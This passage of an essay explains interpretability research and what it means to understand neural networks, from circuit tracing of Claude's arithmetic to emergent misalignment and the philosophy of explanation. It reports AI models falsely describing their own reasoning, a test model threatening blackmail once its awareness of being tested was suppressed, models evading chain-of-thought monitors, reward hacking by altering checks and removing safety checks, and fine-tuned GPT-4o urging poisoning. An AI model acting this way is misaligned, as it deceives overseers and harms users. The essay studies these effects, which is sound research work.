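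The same lookup feature is active in texts that contain no sum. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This would be hard to explain if the model had just memorised sums. But the researchers couldn't say how the model works out that a citation calls for addition, or which numbers to add.

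Researchers can only partly explain how Haiku adds numbers. They know the main steps it uses for small sums and have tested them. In 2020, no one understood GPT-3's addition this well.

### What the model says about its own method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, and it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so Haiku's reply does not describe how it added the numbers.

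The researchers think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to add because training strengthened whatever calculation gave the right number. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the calculation.

However, "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, and the reply is a correct one because anyone who follows its steps will get 95. Although the reply is good evidence that Haiku did not report its own mechanism, it is weak evidence that Haiku understands nothing about addition, since people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. The case also shows that the two readings of "without comprehension" are distinct, as the researchers learned how Haiku adds but Haiku's own account did not improve.

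The model's reports of how it calculates are sometimes accurate. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to solve other problems by writing out its reasoning. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the graph confirmed this. But it could not calculate the cosine of 23,423, and in one test it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have.

In another test, the problem required multiplying a cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to fit it. A reader who saw only the text would have had trouble telling this from a real calculation.

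### Which internal states a model can report

A later study looked for the part of a model's activity that it can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change in the model's internal state at one layer affects its final state, both at the current token and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

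J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ and h_final the state from which the model reads off its next token. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest scores belong to words that the state makes the model more likely to say at some point. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, and they call the states it identifies the J-space.

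For example, researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while asking for the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to the correct ones for China.

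Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and holds a few dozen concepts at a time. Without the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to almost nothing. The researchers also gave the model a Spanish text and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the text was in French but continued it in fluent Spanish.

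This suggests that the model may have given a false account of 36 + 59 because the lookup features lie outside the part of the model that it can report. When someone asks for its method, it could then only repeat the textbook one. This is a guess, because the new experiments used later models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but one of the experiments fits it well. The researchers asked a model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", the results of the two steps. The lens did not show how the model had squared 3 or subtracted 2.

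Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The study has had some outside scrutiny. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the study, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic revised its paper partly in response to their questions.

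### Written reasoning became less informative

Developers also monitor the reasoning that models write before they answer. This takes much less work than tracing features because anyone can read the text. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra support Pachocki's warning that the company can rely on this text less and less.

Monitorability is how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. In Astra's model card, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to try. The company saw no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor,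 GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

Part of the concern is that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models did all their reasoning where nobody could read it. Researchers would then depend much more on methods for examining the inside of the network. The experts were not necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning.

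### How much the graphs leave out

Those methods are still limited. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One gap in the graphs is that they take the attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and offered three options, and it correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model picked 1945, because that step depended mainly on attention. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention as well.

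Another gap comes from the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask for password-stealing software, Haiku refused. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

Names for features can also be wrong. The researchers at first thought one feature detected totals ending in 5, because they judged it only by the texts that activated it, but it was a lookup feature for 6 + 9. They could correct such mistakes because they had a complete table of sums, but no such table exists for the requests that a model ought to refuse.

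A trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Each graph explains the choice of a single token. At two hours per graph, a 1,000-token reply would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Nobody would need to trace every token, but models in 2026 write chains of reasoning far longer than 1,000 tokens.

In May 2025, Anthropic released its circuit tracing tools for use on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), so more people can now do this work. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

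### The dispute over whether explanation can scale

Some researchers expect the field to overcome these obstacles. The best-known forecast is Amodei's bet that reliable diagnosis will be possible within five to ten years. Lindsey and colleagues are also optimistic that their tools will become faster and more reliable, perhaps with AI systems proposing and testing explanations. But they warn that the current method might easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

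Building networks that are easier to explain may also help. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the weights were zero. Each unit then had only a few connections, and the researchers could find compact circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. Such models take a lot of computing power to train, and the researchers did not yet know how to make them large while keeping them easy to explain.

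In 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had also led the work on modular addition. In March the team reported that sparse autoencoders, close relatives of the transcoder, were worse at detecting harmful requests than a probe, which is just a weighted sum of the model's activity fitted to labelled examples. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the team announced the change and said it would pick practical safety problems, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helped.

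In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The model never threatens to blackmail him. But the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails, and when researchers switched off such patterns, it sometimes did threaten blackmail. The researchers learned, without needing a full explanation of the model, that the good result depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested.

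Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the whole approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that years of work had produced little of practical use, and that people can't compress an enormous trained network into an explanation short enough to understand. They would start with patterns of activity across the whole network that correspond to a concept such as honesty, rather than build an explanation from small parts.

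Some evidence supports their view. In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Their explanation of the relevant attention heads worked for the usual labels but only partly for random ones. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their most consistent finding is the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses.

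The argument about compression is a stronger objection to explaining a whole model than to explaining one ability. The explanation of how the model adds 36 and 59 fits in a few sentences, and it predicted which path would fail when researchers interfered with the model.

Working from the top also requires researchers to guess what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues set out to show that Haiku did not plan ahead when writing rhyming verse. They expected it to write one word at a time and find a rhyme only at the end of the line. But when they gave it a line ending in "grab it", the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

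Researchers combine the two approaches. Gurnee and colleagues first worked from the top down, asking which of its states a model could put into words, and then tested individual states by replacing them. They can say that "spider" led the model to answer 8, but the lens doesn't show how the model got from "spider" to the number of legs.

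## Emergent misalignment: broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In a 2025 study of an effect called emergent misalignment, OpenAI's researchers had also changed a model's behaviour by altering its internal patterns. An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the intentions or interests of the people it should serve. In emergent misalignment, developers train a model further on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and it then misbehaves on subjects that the extra training did not cover.

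### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025. They had been testing how well models can describe their own behaviour, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). For one test they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on a small set of examples. They used 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for simple code and the answer contains a security flaw that is never mentioned.

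The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it to rate itself out of 100, it gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment. They investigated further because of the alignment score. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but it gave alarming answers to some harmless questions. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about their husband, it suggested giving him muffins laced with antifreeze.

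The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The same question could get a normal answer from the fine-tuned model on one attempt and a hostile one on the next. GPT-3.5 Turbo misbehaved less often, and GPT-4o mini didn't misbehave at all unless the researchers asked it for code. The effect also appeared in models from other developers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

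Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding". Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) claims that AI experts in a pre-registered survey also failed to predict it, but this is a second-hand claim on an anonymous blog, so it is weak evidence of how surprised the field was.

### The same code, requested for teaching

In his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), co-author Owain Evans describes three comparison models. The team trained one on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason, such as teaching. They trained the third to comply with harmful requests, which is known as jailbreaking. None of the three showed more than trivial misalignment on the eight questions.

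The teaching version is the most informative because its answers also contain insecure code, so writing such code is not enough to cause the effect. It seems to matter that the answer harms a user who asked for something else.

In the third comparison, the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, which suggests that it had not simply lost its restraint. But the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as the erosion of safety alignment, and *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes something similar. The replicators fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same data, then asked it about God and told it to act drunk. An unmodified GPT-4o rated the answers as far more likely to come from a human than its own usual answers. The replicators concluded that fine-tuning had damaged the effects of the later training that turns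 a text predictor into a polite assistant, so the model had gone back to imitating people on the internet.

Evans, one of the original researchers, replied that the right comparison was with the secure-code and teaching versions of the model. Fine-tuning on secure code also made GPT-4o less coherent, but not hostile. He also reports that base models, which are trained only to predict text, show the effect even more strongly in the same tests. Base models were never trained to be polite, so the erosion of that training can't be the whole explanation.

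The replicators admitted that their theory does not fit another experiment, in which Betley's team fine-tuned models on lists of numbers. A model instructed to be evil had produced the lists, which included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned models also gave hostile answers, but only when the questions were formatted like the training data.

### Features for unpleasant characters

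Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied what changes inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the training data doesn't have to be code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every field produced broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

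They then looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder used on Haiku, to describe the activity in GPT-4o's middle layer with 2.1 million features.
2. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
3. They steered the model with each of these. If *h* is the model's internal state and *d* is the direction that represents the feature, steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*d*. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. They chose α so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.
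4. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

Strengthening these features made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The researchers called the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. Some models rewarded for bad advice referred to such a character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona". Several of the other features respond to sarcasm.

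The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the code and advice experiments. It also gave an early warning, because the feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad and the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

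The effect was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, and misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent. They report that this took about 120 examples in one place and 200 in another. Fine-tuning on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced misalignment to 0.5 per cent, but the model was then more likely to write insecure code than it was after training on secure code. Fine-tuning can therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour while leaving more of the narrow misbehaviour in place.

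In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where such features come from, repeating the approach on four open models. Steering a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of answers and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misbehaviour. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

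### Small models and a shared direction

Edward Turner's team, whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of its answers were coherent.

They could even produce it by changing one weight matrix, the table of weights that a layer applies to its input, in the simplest possible way. If the layer normally turns an input *x* into *Wx*, the change makes it

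*Wx* + (*a* · *x*)*b*,

where *a* and *b* are lists of numbers that training adjusts. The layer can then add only one fixed pattern, *b*, in an amount that depends on how well the input matches *a*. A broad change in behaviour can evidently come from a very small change in the network.

Anna Soligo and colleagues averaged a model's internal states over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing the direction reduced misalignment in many models, including models trained on other kinds of bad advice.

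This direction is less universal than it first seemed. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the open model Olmo, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. The model trained on bad medical advice misbehaved in 4.48 per cent of answers. Removing the medical-advice direction reduced this to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 per cent.

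The Olmo result doesn't directly contradict the finding that the toxic persona was active in both the code and the advice versions of GPT-4o, because the two studies used different models and different ways of finding directions. Wang and colleagues also found that the insecure-code model had the most unusual mixture of features and behaviours. But the Olmo result is a reason to doubt that removing one standard direction would fix misaligned models.

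### Misbehaviour from reward hacking

Few developers would deliberately train a model on bad medical advice, but reward hacking occurs in ordinary training. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the test to get a high score, for example by altering the checks its code is supposed to pass.

Wang and colleagues studied a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to do this about 80 per cent of the time. It scored zero for misalignment on their main test, but it was more likely than a comparison model to confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. A version of GPT-4o they fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking also scored zero, although its toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions.

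Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking led to emergent misalignment in production reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that companies use for their products. This is more worrying than the insecure code case because the bad behaviour arises during training, without anyone having to collect examples of it.

The misalignment score depends heavily on the questions, so the OpenAI result is not necessarily a failure to find the same thing. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Two fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions typically still differed a lot on at least one of these behaviours.

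### Where the effect fails to appear

Domingues and colleagues also nearly failed to replicate the effect. They fine-tuned eight recent open models on each of 13 datasets, and the insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on Betley's original questions, though discrimination rose by 18 per cent of the maximum possible increase. They did not test GPT-4o or the Qwen model in which the effect had been strongest, and they trained each combination of model and dataset only once. The result suggests that insecure code is a weak trigger in many models, not that the original finding was wrong.

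Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any dataset, and its overall rate of misbehaviour went from 13.5 to 13.7 per cent. This may be because the fine-tuning method could alter the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Among the eight models, susceptibility was not clearly related to size.

Li and colleagues can partly predict where the misbehaviour will appear. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal state on each training prompt and averaged the results. They then measured how far its state on each test question was from that average. After fine-tuning, the model misbehaved more on the closer questions. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and datasets, where −1 would mean that misbehaviour always falls as distance grows. They correlated averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single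 questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal states before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

Li and colleagues think this refutes the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. Models they simply told to be evil showed no consistent relationship with distance. This is a good objection to the idea that the model's character changes completely, but a weaker one to Wang and colleagues' account, since a persona feature could be more active on some questions than on others.

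Distance also can't explain why the model becomes hostile. Domingues and colleagues trained comparison models on the same prompts from 12 of their datasets, but with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. A distance calculated from the prompts alone is identical in both cases, so it can't predict whether bad behaviour will occur, though it can help forecast how far the behaviour will spread.

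### Why training strengthens the wrong thing

In the other trained systems, such as the network that learned modular addition, the capability improved the system's score in training. In Betley's experiment, the loss depended only on the code. No training example included a question about husbands or world domination, and no hostile answer lowered the loss. The principle that a search finds whatever passes its test explains why the model learned to write insecure code, but not why it became hostile.

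Evans suggests that the hostility is a side effect of the easiest way to predict the code, which is to treat the assistant as malicious. A malicious assistant might hide security flaws in its answers much more often than a helpful one would. Suppose, to simplify, that a model initially treats the assistant as malicious with a probability of 1 per cent, and that a malicious assistant is nine times as likely as a helpful one to write such code. Each example then multiplies the odds by nine, so three examples raise them from 1:99 to 729:99, a probability of about 88 per cent. If the user asks for insecure code in order to teach a class, a helpful assistant is as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the odds don't change. This would explain why the teaching version stayed aligned.

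But the model could have predicted the code equally well by becoming malicious only when it writes code. Evans points out that none of the training examples discourages the broader change, because they all show bad behaviour. When his team trained a model to write insecure code only if the prompt contained a certain trigger, its misalignment also appeared only with the trigger.

An absence of opposing pressure still doesn't explain why the broad solution wins. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, stress that many parameter settings can fit the training data equally well and behave differently elsewhere. They describe a result about Bayesian inference, an idealised form of learning, in which a simpler solution can beat a more accurate one when data is limited. Applied to this case, the broad solution wins after *n* examples roughly as long as

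(extra complexity of the narrow solution) × log *n* > (extra loss of the broad solution) × *n*.

If the extra complexity is 2 and the extra loss is 0.001, for example, Bayesian inference favours the broad solution until *n* reaches about 20,000, well above the 6,000 examples Betley's team used. These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't follow Bayesian inference exactly. But Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind. Domingues and colleagues still describe the cause as contested, partly because supporters of different theories have tested them on different models and data.

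### How much does steering explain?

In February 2025, the broad misbehaviour met most of the conditions for deep emergence. It was a property of the whole model, and nobody had specified it. The model gave hostile answers to a fifth of questions, a repeatable rate far above that of the comparison models, though one could object that this is too low to count as "reliably". Whether the misbehaviour met the access condition is less clear, because Betley's team had full access to the open models but could train GPT-4o only through OpenAI's interface and could not look inside it.

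The persona features made the emergence shallower by providing an explanation that researchers could test. In experiments that could have shown no effect, strengthening the toxic persona feature changed GPT-4o's behaviour, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less hostile. Researchers can also use the feature to detect misalignment before the usual test does.

Still, people can control something without knowing how it works, as they do with anaesthetics. Steering identifies a part that matters, but doesn't show how it works with the others. Nobody has traced how the toxic persona feature leads from a question about a husband to antifreeze, or used it to calculate that GPT-4o should misbehave in 20 per cent of answers rather than 2 or 80. By comparison, the formula for modular addition predicts the network's score for every possible answer. Wang and colleagues say that they have a limited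 understanding of how the features relate to behaviour, and that researchers may have to study the circuits that connect them.

Wang and colleagues also knew what to look for, because Betley's team had already discovered the misbehaviour and written questions that brought it out. When they ignored those questions and looked only at the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona was still among the 100 features that had risen most. But they could not say whether researchers could pick out the harmful features from such a list if nobody had yet seen the model misbehave.

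## Whether engineers understand systems they cannot explain

The researchers who made GPT-4o hostile knew exactly how they had trained it. They could measure how often it misbehaved, and other researchers could make it behave better by weakening one feature. But nobody could say how the model got from a complaint about a husband to a suggestion of antifreeze. Whether these researchers understood the model depends on which of these they were supposed to understand:

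- the building process, including the data, the loss and the update rule
- the general pattern of performance, such as how scores change with size
- the internal mechanism that produces the behaviour
- a single output, such as one word or one wrong answer

People can understand how a system works without being able to predict what it will do. Physicists know the mechanism of a double pendulum, for example, but can't say where it will be in a minute.

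Neuroscientists have a practical interest in these distinctions. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asks what it would mean to understand an artificial network when researchers know its full wiring, the behaviour of every unit, its learning rule and its whole training history. Neuroscientists would like to have such data about a brain. If complete data about a much simpler network isn't enough to understand it, they need to know what else to look for.

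### What philosophers count as understanding

Michael Strevens holds that scientists understand why something happens when they grasp a correct explanation of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku says it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but reading this textbook account doesn't help anyone understand how the model adds them, because the account is false. An explanation that no one can take in doesn't provide understanding either. Strevens also argued, in his book *Depth* (2008), that a good explanation leaves out whatever makes no difference to the result. A printout of every multiplication inside a network would therefore be a poor explanation of how it adds, even for someone who could read all of it. By this standard, Adrian Thompson did not understand his evolved circuit in 1997, but he and Paul Layzell understood most of it by 1999.

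Kareem Khalifa (2017) also ties understanding to explanation but says it comes in degrees. Someone who believes an approximately true explanation has a minimal understanding, which improves as they learn more of the explanation and have better evidence for it. On this view, propeller designers in 1920 understood thrust, because they were right that blades work like wings, and later theorists understood it better. Researchers likewise have some understanding of how Haiku adds small numbers. This view seems to fit engineering better than a simple yes or no, since most of the explanations engineers use are incomplete.

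Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) start from theories instead. They call a theory intelligible to scientists who can see its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. In their view, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it that passes the usual tests of logic and evidence. For example, anyone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

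In the Game of Life, people who know about gliders can see at once that one will keep travelling along its diagonal until it hits something, but nobody can see at a glance that the R pentomino will settle down. In the networks that learned modular addition by the Pizza method, a reader can tell without calculating any cosines that numbers on opposite sides of the circle will cause trouble. De Regt and Dieks accept that this also depends on the reader's skills, since someone who had never studied geometry might see nothing. Developers of large language models can rarely foresee behaviour in this way, because they have hardly any theory of the mechanism to reason from.

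According to James Woodward, people who have an explanation can say how the result would change if somebody intervened on one factor and left the rest alone. Researchers can answer some of these what-if questions about Haiku. They can predict whether suppressing a group of features will spoil the last digit of a sum or its rough size, but not which wrong answer the model will give. In emergent misalignment, they know that strengthening the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o hostile, but not the steps in between.

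Woodward's approach is useful here because it identifies which questions engineers can answer. A doctor who knows that a larger dose of anaesthetic will deepen unconsciousness can answer a what-if question without knowing how the drug works. The doctor understands how the effect depends on the dose, which is part of the pattern of performance. Counting this as understanding may seem too generous, but it would be a mistake only if it were counted as understanding the mechanism.

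Peter Lipton argued in 2009 that people can understand something without having an explanation of it. He thought that people can sometimes get the benefits of an explanation, such as knowing what caused an event or seeing that it had to happen, in other ways. Someone who watches a mechanical model of the solar system may see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky without being able to put it into words. A defender of Strevens could reply that this person has grasped an explanation and only lacks the words for it.

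People who train neural networks have some of this practical understanding. For instance, they look at charts of the units' activity to see whether learning has stalled. This understanding helps them build networks, but it helps much less with explaining the mechanism, which they need to be able to put into words. A researcher with only a wordless sense of how Haiku adds could not have told colleagues which features to suppress to test that idea.

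### Makers' knowledge and the training recipe

In 1710 the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico argued that one can fully know only what one has made. He held that only God fully knows nature, because God made it, but that people can know mathematics because they construct it themselves. Vico later extended the idea to human history and institutions.

The Game of Life is a problem for Vico's principle that people know what they make, even within mathematics, because Conway made all the rules without knowing all their consequences. The principle works better for things that people assemble part by part, such as Paul Rendell's Turing machine in Life. Applied to a neural network, it suggests that engineers know the training recipe they wrote but not the parameter values that training produces.

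Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) proposes that researchers should concentrate, at least for now, on the recipe for training a network. A program of under 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what those lines do. The trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. The recipe is also more useful for further work, because people can use it to train networks for other tasks, while they can do little with the finished weights beyond the original task.

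They set a demanding test for understanding a trained network. They say that a useful description of how it works would let people program a powerful network directly, without training it. They doubt that such a description exists for complex tasks, because people can usually understand something only if they can compress it. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. No one has found a short list of rules for playing Go perfectly, despite many attempts to distil the game in books.

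But the number of cases doesn't determine how long the rules must be. There are 10³² ways to choose two numbers of up to sixteen digits, and one short procedure can add any such pair. Lillicrap and Kording's better argument is that the world is full of facts that no rule can generate. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. A network that performs as well as a person needs a vast number of such facts.

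People can't shorten a telephone directory much, but they can easily explain how to find a number in it. A language model might likewise store millions of facts and retrieve them by a method that researchers can describe. The argument from compression is therefore a stronger objection to writing out everything a model stores than to explaining how it adds numbers or retrieves the name of a capital city.

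Later research on small networks gives more reason for hope. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that grokking, in which a general method replaces memorised examples, usually makes a network simpler, as measured by its minimum description length (the length of its shortest description). But it also describes interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on the basic concepts. Since 2019, researchers have learned to explain some mechanisms, but they have not shown that they can explain a whole language model.

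Knowing the recipe also has limits that Lillicrap and Kording don't discuss. Small transformers that differ only in their random seed can end up with different abilities, so the recipe alone can't explain why one of them adds long numbers and another doesn't. Jan Betley's team knew every example they had used to fine-tune GPT-4o, but the result still surprised them. Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether people will eventually understand trained networks, whether only a more intelligent machine will, or whether it is impossible.

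### Opacity and transparency

Philosophers of science have discussed a similar problem in computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the elements that matter for knowing its result. It is essentially opaque if the person, by nature, could never know them all. He considers most simulations essentially opaque to people, since no group of humans could work through all the calculations. He says that before the 1940s, scientists could not automate the steps from a theory to its application in a way that made some of those steps completely inaccessible to them.

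Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that this raises few new philosophical problems. For example, they said that the equations of a double pendulum, which people need a computer to solve, relate to the world in the same way as those of a simple pendulum. Humphreys replied that applying a model to the world also involves the calculation, which people can't follow in detail. He added that the opacity would disappear if someone found an exact formula. On his definition, then, a forecast can be opaque even when people can fully explain the system it describes.

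Whether the modular addition network is opaque depends on which elements of its process are "relevant", and Humphreys says that this varies with the kind of process. The network will probably always be opaque to people if every multiplication is relevant, but it stopped being opaque in 2023 if only the steps of the rotation method are. Someone checking whether the computer made an error in a particular sum needs the multiplications, but most of them aren't needed to understand how the network adds.

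Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replaces the single idea of opacity with three kinds of transparency, each of which is possible without the others:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how its code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

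Each kind of transparency helps people find different mistakes. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same model with two software packages and discovered errors in the code that their field had not noticed, which was a failure of structural transparency. Balloon-borne telescopes need run transparency because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the data even when the algorithm and the code are sound.

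Creel also rejects a suggestion from Humphreys's earlier work that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine every step. Examining every step could take longer than a lifetime, and someone who did so might still not see how the steps work together or what the program would do with another input.

Thompson had the configuration bits for every cell of his circuit, but he lacked functional transparency until he and Layzell worked out what the parts did. They never achieved full run transparency, because they couldn't measure the physical effect that made the timing work. Language-model developers, by contrast, can record every number in a run and know the learning algorithm, but they mostly don't know the algorithm that the model has learned. Creel includes both algorithms under functional transparency but suggests distinguishing them where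 it helps. The distinction is essential for language models, because a developer could otherwise claim to know "the algorithm" after explaining only how training works.

Schoeman (2024), in *Epistemic Opacity*, a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, argues that opacity is an expected, emergent feature of networks, as it is of brains, and may not be a problem. Schoeman uses two criteria for emergence: scientists struggle to explain the property satisfactorily, and the property is not just the sum of what the parts contribute. But opacity is a difficulty in explaining, so it meets the first criterion almost by definition. The modular addition network shows that a property can meet the second criterion without being opaque, since its ability to add comes from how its parts are organised and researchers can explain it.

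### Learning about the world from an opaque model

A scientist may want to understand a disease rather than the network that predicts it. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) discusses a model that uses medical records to predict conditions such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than competing models. People can't follow how it makes these predictions, but Sullivan argues that doctors learn little about schizophrenia from it mainly because they lack scientific evidence connecting what the model has found to the disease, a problem she calls link uncertainty.

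Sullivan contrasts this with networks that identify skin cancer from photographs. They are just as complex, but doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a mole is connected with melanoma. She also points out that people can learn from a simulation without knowing all the details of its code. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing, households move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. Regardless of how it is programmed, the model suggests that even mild preferences could produce segregated neighbourhoods.

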